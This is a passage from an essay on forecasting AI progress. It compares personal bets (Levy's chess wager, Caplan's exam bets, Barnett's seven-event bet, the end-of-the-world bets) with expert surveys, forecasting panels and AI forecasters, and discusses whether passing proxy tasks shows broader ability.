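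Bargaining also gives both people a reason to hide what they think. Omar wants a low price, so he may pretend to believe 50%, while Ruth may pretend to believe 40% to get a higher one. If they exaggerate much more, they won't agree on a price.

Ruth and Omar may also influence each other, as Ramsey expected. Omar's eagerness to bet is a sign that he knows something. If Ruth raises her estimate to 40% because of it, and Omar lowers his to 50% because of her reluctance, their total expected gain falls from $30 to $10. If they moved a little closer still, they would agree and have nothing to bet on. Bets therefore tend to happen between people who give little weight to each other's opinions.

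### David Levy's chess bet

In August 1968, at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh, the Scottish chess champion David Levy won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500, then worth $1,250, that none would. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), their host, Donald Michie, joined in and took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

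Levy recalled in *The History of Computer Chess* that he was earning £895 a year, so his £500 stake was more than half his annual income. This looks like strong evidence of conviction, and it shows why the odds alone can mislead. An even-odds bet breaks even at a 50% chance of winning only for someone who values every pound equally. Suppose Levy had one year's pay to his name and each doubling of his money was worth the same to him, a standard way to represent risk aversion. He would then have needed to be about 65% sure of winning to stake £500, but only 51% sure to stake £50.

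Small stakes give people little reason to think hard about a bet, but large stakes discourage them from accepting the odds that match their beliefs. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) argues that what else the bettor owns also matters, comparing a bet to a single asset in an investor's portfolio. Someone with all her savings in AI companies might sensibly bet against an AI milestone she expects to happen, because the bet pays out when her shares do badly.

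Levy had no opponent for nine years. In a passage reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he wrote that no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile until Chess 4.5 began doing well in 1977. He then won three short challenge matches. In each, he won the first game and the programmers conceded the second. The stake had meanwhile doubled to £1,000, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. In late August 1978, he played the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, in Toronto. The Chessprogramming wiki records that he drew the first game, won the second and third, and lost the fourth. He won the match 3.5 to 1.5 and collected his money.

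Deep Thought, a chess computer built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989. McCarthy had predicted that a computer would do this within ten years, and it took twenty-one. The bet showed that he was too optimistic but not by how much, since Levy would have won the same £500 if it had taken eleven. They would both have learned much more from a set of smaller bets with deadlines in 1978, 1988 and 1998.

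Still, without the wager, McCarthy could truthfully have said in 1989 that he had always expected a computer to beat Levy.

### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 Caplan reported that ChatGPT had got a D in his latest labour economics midterm. He thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and expected AI to be one of them. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed. Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms of their bet.

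By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. He will mark its answers as if a student had written them. If the system gets an A or A− on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance, on terms meant to allow for expected inflation. Because Caplan has money on the marks he gives, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may throw out a flawed or unfairly marked exam and substitute an older one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled.

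Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of an A on each exam in 2029, it would have only an 11% chance of getting at least five As. Caplan now put his own chance of winning the bet at 10–15%, which implies that an AI would have about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

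Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers on his blog, though friends who knew the subject told him it hadn't. GPT-4 then got the same grade on a different midterm, scoring 74 out of 90, as reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Barnett had also marked GPT-4's attempt at the original exam. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he agreed on the grade but was not yet sure the model was good enough to win the bet.

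Caplan did not concede, and neither man appears to have announced a settlement since. But he published the unfavorable results himself, with every answer and mark, and wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He probably did this less because of the $500 than because he had told the public exactly what would show that he was wrong, and people were watching.

He also had more to lose than most, because until then he had won every public bet that had come due. Because a bettor chooses his bets, a perfect record shows that he can recognize a favourable bet, but not that he is well calibrated. Someone who accepts only even-odds bets that he is 95% sure of winning has a 36% chance of winning twenty in a row. One of Caplan's readers similarly objected to his method, saying that anyone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every one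 that transforms the world.

Opponents also choose whether to bet. When asked why people who believe in betting don't bet more, Caplan said that getting people who were wrong to bet was "like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). He took their reluctance as a sign that they did not really believe what they said, but they may have declined because they noticed that he only bets when he expects to win.

### Seven events before 2026

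Barnett bet against AI progress nine months before he bet on it in a wager with Caplan. In April 2022, someone on the forum LessWrong wrote that there was a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI systems within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had missed.

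| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on computing worth $1 billion | They would lose easily if computing for training kept doubling every six months |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
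| AI solves over 80% of the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS | Wrong programs could pass the test's checks |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The person whose view they relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | Probably a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had not worked out how far ordinary drivers go without one |

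Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version with a 2030 deadline and staked $1,500 to win $500.

Most people on the forum did not accept, and one commenter wondered whether they believed what they said about AI arriving soon. This is Kant's test again, but it fails here. Helm-Burger's odds make sense only for someone who is at least 75% sure that two of the seven events will happen by 2030, and the post that started the argument had claimed only "over 30%" for something more extreme. Barnett replied that anyone who expected dangerous AI soon should think the seven events much more likely, because they fell so far short of it. He had a point about the mathematics. But another commenter could imagine an AI that takes over the world without ever learning to wash dishes, and someone who believes that is possible could decline the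 bet without contradicting himself.

The return was also low. Even someone certain of winning would earn $500 on $1,500 over almost eight years, which is less than 4% a year, and a commenter pointed out that an index fund should do better. Barnett and Besiroglu had tried to reduce this problem by offering to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts. In MacAskill and Moll's bet, nobody hands over any money until the bet is decided, and the sums rise with consumer prices, but each bettor has to trust the other to pay in 2034. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on AI's economic effects that runs until the end of 2044, when the money may matter less to either of them than how they are remembered.

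Soon after the offer, in mid-2022, a Google model called Minerva solved more than half of the MATH problems. Barnett downloaded the problems, read them, and found that an ordinary maths website could solve some of them. He had relied on what other people said about their difficulty, and had not noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a small and outdated model. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50%. By November he expected to lose, and in March 2023 he conceded, almost three years early. Besiroglu conceded that December.

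Neither man had clearly lost when he conceded. Barnett still disputed that GPT-4 had passed 80% on every MMLU subject, since only its average was public, but he thought winning on a technicality would not be interesting. He and Tamay Besiroglu would have lost anyway, because AI systems passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad before the deadline, although the conditions involving a robot and a Tesla had not been met. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still put their chance of winning at 8%. Manifold traders put Caplan's chance of winning against Barnett at 7%.

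This episode counts against the claim that stakes make people careful. Barnett had up to $1,000 and a public promise at stake, but he did not open the data before he made the offer, and he was "quite shocked" afterwards at his own reasoning. No opponent pointed out the mistakes either, since an opponent who spots weak terms in his favour has good reason to keep quiet and accept. The bet did make Barnett examine his errors one by one in public, which few people do for an opinion they expressed in conversation.

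It also showed that a bettor's reputation can be at greater risk than the money. Some commenters thought $1,000 was too little to count, and others said it was a lot to them. Barnett worried that people would treat a loss as proof that he had been deeply wrong, although he had never been very confident and even thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, but people who hear that he lost are unlikely to ask about the odds.

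### When the prediction is a catastrophe

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has no reason to take an ordinary bet on it, because nobody would be alive to pay them if they won. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

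This is a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if he is wrong, so the implied probability depends on interest rates. If money can earn a return of *r* a year above inflation, and the bet lasts *T* years, the two sides break even when the chance of catastrophe is

**1 − (1 + r)^T / 2**

Over thirteen years, the break-even chance of catastrophe is 50% with no return above inflation, 35% with a return of 2% a year, and zero at 5.5%, because Caplan could then double his money without betting. He described the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced that he had made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for $500 in 2030. Because this bet has less than four years to run, the chance of catastrophe must be at least about 46% for it to be a good deal for Colbourn, assuming a 2% return.

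The design requires the optimist to trust the pessimist to repay him. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save, so he may have no money left in 2030. Commenters on *Betting on bad futures* raised this problem with a similar scheme, and one replied that the borrower could still work to pay off the debt. The pessimist also gains only if he has a use for the money before the world ends, and a bank may lend him more on better terms.

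Caplan has never met anyone who claims to be borrowing heavily because of AI, and he treats this as evidence that pessimists do not take their own view seriously. This is weak evidence, because a person who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2030 has good reason to be alarmed but still expects an 80% chance of having to repay whatever she borrows. Yudkowsky may also have accepted his bet with Caplan for reasons other than the financial terms, since it required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's amazing record of winning bets to keep the world from ending.

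Bets on milestones that come well before any catastrophe avoid most of these difficulties. Helm-Burger said he was betting only on "frightening progress" by 2030, and that he expected to be around afterward to collect.

### Whether money makes forecasts more accurate

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Hanson argued that universities tend to reward researchers for being popular rather than right. He proposed a market in which scientists would bet on disputed questions, to give them clear incentives to be careful and honest. Tabarrok thinks Hanson has been proved right. His Marginal Revolution post *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a project that repeated 21 social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Before the results came in, a prediction market did very well at identifying which findings would hold up.

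That is good evidence for markets, but it does not separate the effect of money from the effect of combining many people's judgements. A better test began with a bet. Emile Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a prediction market with play money and modest cash prizes for the best performers. He recalled in Jewish World Review that he challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to show that real money gave more accurate predictions. They staked a bottle of Californian wine against a French one.

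Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared NewsFutures, a play-money market, with TradeSports, a real-money market, on more than 200 American football games in the 2003–04 season. The two markets were equally accurate, and both did much better than most individual forecasters. They suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money may encourage people to look for information, but it also gives the most influence to whoever has the most to spend, whereas traders in a play-money market can become rich only by predicting correctly.

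Football may be a poor guide to AI milestones, since teams play every week and anyone can look up their results. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money ones for events outside sport. Perhaps money matters more when useful information takes effort to find, as it did with the MATH problems that Barnett had not read.

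Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran another experiment, in which no one staked real money. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a play-money market or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores. Together, the participants forecast 261 geopolitical events. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than the market when forecasters worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the average for excessive caution.

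All these studies measured groups, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet. A personal bet has only two bettors, so its odds may depend as much on bargaining as on evidence. None of the experiments tested whether Ruth would forecast better with $70 at stake than with a dated note and a Brier score. The geopolitical forecasters show that people can forecast well without a stake, as long as someone scores their forecasts.

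## The case for relying on expert surveys and forecasting panels

Barnett later thought he and Besiroglu had misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad because they relied on the opinion of one person, who had exaggerated its difficulty. If they had asked a hundred people, some would have overrated the difficulty and others underrated it, so the errors would have partly cancelled out.

### Why averaging helps

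Ruth gives the holiday-booking system a 15% chance and Omar gives it 45%. If they average their forecasts they get 30%, which earns a Brier score of 0.49 if the system succeeds and 0.09 if it fails. Their separate scores average 0.51 and 0.11. The combined forecast does better by about 0.02 either way, because of an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

**squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts**

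So an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, and it gains most when the members disagree. It can still score worse than the best member. If the system fails, Ruth's forecast alone would score 0.02, but nobody knows in advance whether to rely on Ruth or Omar.

Averaging forecasts cancels errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose each of 400 researchers typically misdates a milestone by ten years. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by half a year. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be off by about 5.5 years, compared with 6.1 years for just ten researchers, and adding thousands more will hardly help. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same models improve, so their errors are probably correlated. Beyond the first few dozen people, adding different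 kinds of people helps more than adding more of the same kind.

Surveys also have practical advantages. They can cover tasks as varied as laundry, house wiring and pop songs, whereas Cotra chose all ten of her tasks herself and Ruth's list is mostly about holidays. Researchers can repeat the same questions years later to see how opinion has changed. They also don't need to find an opponent, which can be difficult. Levy waited nine years for a program worth playing, and most of the people Barnett and Besiroglu challenged did not accept.

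### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts leads the best-known series of expert surveys. Her team asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when they expect AI to reach specific milestones.

| Year | Respondents | 50% chance that AI can do all tasks | 50% chance that AI can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
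| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Asterisk, and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, describes the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, as "coming soon."

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 2023 survey was run. The researchers collected about 21,800 names from six conferences and journals and found working email addresses for 18,459. They kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would be no more likely than others to reply. After a trial showed that payment raised the response rate, they offered everyone $50.

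Each respondent estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, and each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. Marcus and Brundage also required only that a task be possible, but they appointed judges to decide. The survey has no judge, and nobody can easily check what a laboratory could have done if it had tried.

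Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

### From thousands of answers to one date

News reports tend to give a single date, such as 2047. Grace and her colleagues reached it by fitting a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, to show how that person's probability rises over time. They then averaged all the curves in each year, and the average reaches 50% in 2047. This date is easily mistaken for the middle answer.

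A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, for whom the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. Such distortions had little effect on the combined date.

The choice between a mean and a median matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2060 at 5%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. The mean is 39% and the median is 10%, but neither figure shows that the researchers fall into two camps. Adamczewski found this pattern in the answers about automating all occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another put it near 100%.

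Adamczewski arrived at 2073 by using medians and combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations, but had very little confidence that the median was an improvement. The report advises more firmly against publishing a single date. It suggests giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range of opinion. The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

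### Answers that depend on the question

People who were asked for a year expected AI to arrive sooner than people who were asked for a probability. In 2023, the median respondent asked for a year gave a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks within 20 years. The median respondent asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% within 40. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues estimated that the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. They gave both versions of the question equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate.

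The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is even wider. Respondents estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. The seven-decade difference probably does not reflect respondents'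 considered views.

Asterisk gives a simpler explanation, that many respondents had no settled opinion and came up with one on the spot. Someone who works on robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do every job. Repeating the survey partly tested this. People with a firm expectation should name the same calendar year in 2022 as in 2016 unless they have learned something new, while people who always say "in about six years" will name a year six years later. Across 32 milestones, the median date became three years later, halfway between the two.

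The effect of question framing can be far larger when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked.

Ruth can check her own forecasts in the same way. If she gives a 15% chance of success by the end of 2027 but a 50% chance by mid-2028, she needs a reason to think the chance rises so much in six months. If she has none, at least one of her forecasts is wrong, and she can find this out without waiting for any result.

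### Who replies, and how carefully

A large sample doesn't correct for people choosing whether to take part. If the 15% who reply give a milestone a 50% chance on average, and the other 85% would have given it 30%, the true average is 33%. The error is the same whether 300 or 3,000 people replied.

AI Impacts argues that the bias in its surveys is small. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so not many people left because they disliked the topic. But some groups replied less often. People with a first degree from Asia, for example, were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and they expected AI to do all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the combined date slightly earlier.

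*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey, found that respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. The skew towards universities could matter for milestones, since the people who knew how close AI was to passing the exam when Bill Gates set his biology challenge worked at OpenAI.

Respondents also have little time and nothing at stake. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, including questions about AI's effects on society, and pays $50 regardless of how careful the answers are. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are AI experts who, as far as the researchers know, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

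### Slower panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding format in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Over four months in 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people selected for their excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) revised their forecasts in four stages, working partly in teams. The organizers awarded prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

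Forecasters cannot wait until 2100 to be paid, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It works if thinking hard about a question is the best way to predict a careful group's answer, but it also rewards people for predicting a mistake that the group shares.

Only nine of the AI experts gave a date for "advanced AI", which the tournament defined by four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Their median was 2046, while the superforecasters' was 2060. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35%. One or two of the nine experts changing their minds could have caused that increase.

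Experienced forecasters can also give inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, with no reward for accuracy, 78 superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output reaching at least 15% above its previous yearly peak. When asked about the same growth by 2100 without the "transformative AI" label, they gave a median of 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves.

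The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts repeatedly since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Readers can therefore look up the reasons for a forecast, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly don't provide.

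LEAP also defines its terms more carefully than many public forecasters do. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 with an investor's annual report that predicted "AGI 2027" but did not define artificial general intelligence. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The survey's median date for reaching that threshold was 2050.

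Good definitions don't help readers who see only a summary. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. A reader argued that this misreported the responses, and the institute changed the wording. The scenario would also be hard to judge because it combines prize-worthy novels, new cures for cancer, and research that takes days instead of years, and AI might well manage the research but not the novels.

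### Surveys and bets compared

| | Personal bet | Expert survey | Panel or tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | One or two people, who may have read the same things | Many people answering separately, with shared assumptions | Members may correct one another's mistakes or copy them |
| Expertise | Often deep in the bettor's own work and thin elsewhere | AI research, but seldom forecasting | Specialists, often alongside people with a forecasting record |
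| Incentive | Reputation, and money in a wager | A flat fee, if any | Sometimes prizes for accuracy and good arguments |
| Specificity | As exact as the bettor or opponent insists on | A sentence or two, with no judge | Often detailed criteria |
| Feedback | On a date the bettor chooses | Often decades away | Within a few years on short-run questions |
| What the forecaster learns | How good their own expectations were | Very little | Other people's arguments, and sometimes a score |

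In the table, panels come out ahead for someone who wants to know when AI will reach a milestone. They can draw on more knowledge than Ruth can, and they are less likely to be misled by one person's blind spot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, which suggests that both are worth including on a panel.

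Bets have the advantage in the last two rows. A researcher who told Grace in 2023 that AI would do all tasks by 2047 may have retired before anyone can check the forecast, and Grace's team published the answers only anonymously. Ruth will have a result under her own name at the end of 2027. Her question is also about family holidays, which no panel is likely to ask about.

### Forecasts from AI

Until recently, Ruth could have hired a panel of superforecasters to answer her question, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts the cost at thousands of dollars and the wait at weeks. She no longer needs a panel, because AI forecasters can now do comparable work much faster.

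An AI forecaster is usually a language model in a harness built for forecasting. Cassi AI's forecaster breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by Metaculus that a good harness improves forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

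Testing AI forecasting systems on past events is risky, because information about the outcome can leak into their research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as grounds for distrusting claims of superhuman forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead uses questions that have not yet been resolved. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the models.

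The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often involve one-off events. AI had already caught up in May on questions generated from data such as share prices, where it helps to look up many figures quickly.

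Good Judgment, a company with its own pool of superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than if they had simply repeated that price, and none reliably did better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. A high rank on these questions may therefore mainly show that a forecaster knows when to keep the market price, which may not help with Ruth's holiday, where there is no market price.

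Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots compete on the same questions in the same season. Its ten professionals led the best ten bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The results also show a limit to averaging, since a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals. An average beats its typical member, but with enough weak members it will do worse than the best few.

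On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier, he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

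On this evidence, AI forecasters are roughly equal to top humans on standard questions. They have done worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in policy would affect the crime rate. They may also be worse at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, though some experts he spoke to doubt that this is a real exception.

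### What is left for a personal bet

Suppose Ruth describes her bet with Omar to an AI forecaster, which gives the booking system a 40% chance. If she only wants to know whether she will still need a travel agent in 2028, she should probably accept that estimate, perhaps raising it a little because the question is about AI.

Copying the forecaster's number would not test her own judgement. But if she has already written down 15% and 40% is right, her Brier score will be worse by about 0.06 on average, which is the square of the gap between the two probabilities. The forecaster's reasons may be more useful to her than its number. She might discover that a system she has never tried can already get past airline payment pages, or that the forecaster has overlooked the rule that parents may not correct the AI's work.

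Ruth should stick to her own number only if she knows something the forecaster couldn't look up, such as how strict a judge her sister will be. Even then, she has reason to be careful about adjusting a good forecast, because hundreds of ForecastBench entrants did worse than the price they were given. She can record her first guess, the outside forecast and her final answer for every entry on her list. After enough entries, she can see whether her adjustments help.

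Wagers will probably change more than private lists. If Ruth and Omar both consult the same forecaster and trust it completely, they will agree on 40% and have nothing to bet on. If only Omar consults it, Ruth is unknowingly betting against a machine's forecast. They could agree to exchange written probabilities before either consults it. If they still want to bet after reading the forecast, they can ask each other which part they reject. Omar may think it gives too much weight to last year's failures, while Ruth may think it underestimates how hard it is to get a hotel to answer the phone.

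## The objection that passing a task does not show the expected ability

Ruth thinks that anyone who can plan and book a family trip must have good judgement about money, people and things that go wrong, and could probably organize a house move as well. This makes the holiday a proxy task, which people choose because they think success would show a broader ability. If a system passes, Ruth will be tempted to conclude that it could manage the house move too.

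She bases that conclusion on what she knows about people, whose abilities tend to occur together, but a machine may have one ability without the others. A system might satisfy nearly every brief by booking each family into the same chain of all-inclusive resorts, where the kitchen caters for any diet and the front desk deals with any complaint. Omar would win his $70, but the system would be no help with a house move.

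Developers who want to pass a famous test also have a reason to look for such shortcuts, because they can use any method, and giving a machine the broad ability is usually one of the hardest. The first system to pass is therefore likely to lack that ability, which makes its result the least informative even though it gets the most attention.

### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

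In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. It used chips designed for chess to examine up to 200 million positions a second, and scored each one using rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not talk about poetry or even play draughts.

At that speed, a program can examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, a typical time for one move. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn, so checking every line would take the program not quite seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If it skips lines that cannot affect its choice, it can at best double that depth. Deep Blue looked at so many positions that it could manage with much cruder judgement about which ones mattered than Kasparov needed, since he could consider only a tiny fraction as many.

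Hofstadter gave no date, so nobody can score his guess as a forecast of when computers would win. He was wrong about what winning required. He had begun to accept this by February 1996, when Deep Blue won a game in an earlier match that Kasparov went on to win. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

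Few people had trouble deciding what to conclude about Deep Blue, because its engineers could explain how it worked and it only played chess. It is harder to draw conclusions about a modern AI model, which does thousands of things by methods its developers only partly understand.

### Five pictures

Compositionality means building a whole from parts according to how the parts relate. "A red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball" contain the same words, so a system can draw both correctly only if it keeps track of which object has which colour. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander announced that he had won a bet that AI would be able to illustrate five prompts of this general kind, and he described the result as mastery of image compositionality.

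In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but rejected the claim of mastery. The five prompts had been public for about three years, so they might have entered the training data, and developers could have made extra training examples to fix these failures. He also argued from cognitive psychology that very different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a few answers are weak evidence of which mechanism produced them.

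He also tried new prompts. He asked GPT-4o, the model Alexander had used, for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms and the bear had two heads.

Marcus is right that five pictures cannot show mastery. The model's failures on his tests are weaker evidence that it had learned the answers to the bet's prompts, because his stage prompt was also harder than those prompts. When he tried a prompt more like them, for a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, GPT-4o got it right. A model that had improved in general but still made mistakes when a picture had many unusual parts would have produced similar results.

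To tell the two explanations apart, he would need many new prompts that were no harder than the old ones. Suppose a model draws all five public prompts correctly but only three of five new ones. If the two sets were equally difficult for the model, chance alone would put both failures among the new prompts 22% of the time, so ten pictures would not be enough.

Marcus ended by offering Alexander a new bet, predicting that at the end of 2027 it would still be easy to find failures of compositionality that even a teenager would notice. The bet needs a definition of "easy". His own trial could provide a basis for one, since he found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

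### The bet on number theory papers

On 9 March 2025 Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer and number theorist at the University of Toronto, mocked the claim that AI would soon do everything better than people by writing on X that it would smell flowers for them. This led him to argue with Tamay Besiroglu, who had conceded his bet against rapid AI progress 15 months earlier and was now on the other side. Litt expected AI to do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750.

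Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, set out the terms on Manifold:

| Term | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| Task | Write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in the field, was publishing in 2025 |
| Deadline | March 2030 |
| Permitted help | No detailed guidance on the mathematics, and at most $100,000 of computing per paper |
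| Attempts | The AI must be able to do it repeatedly |
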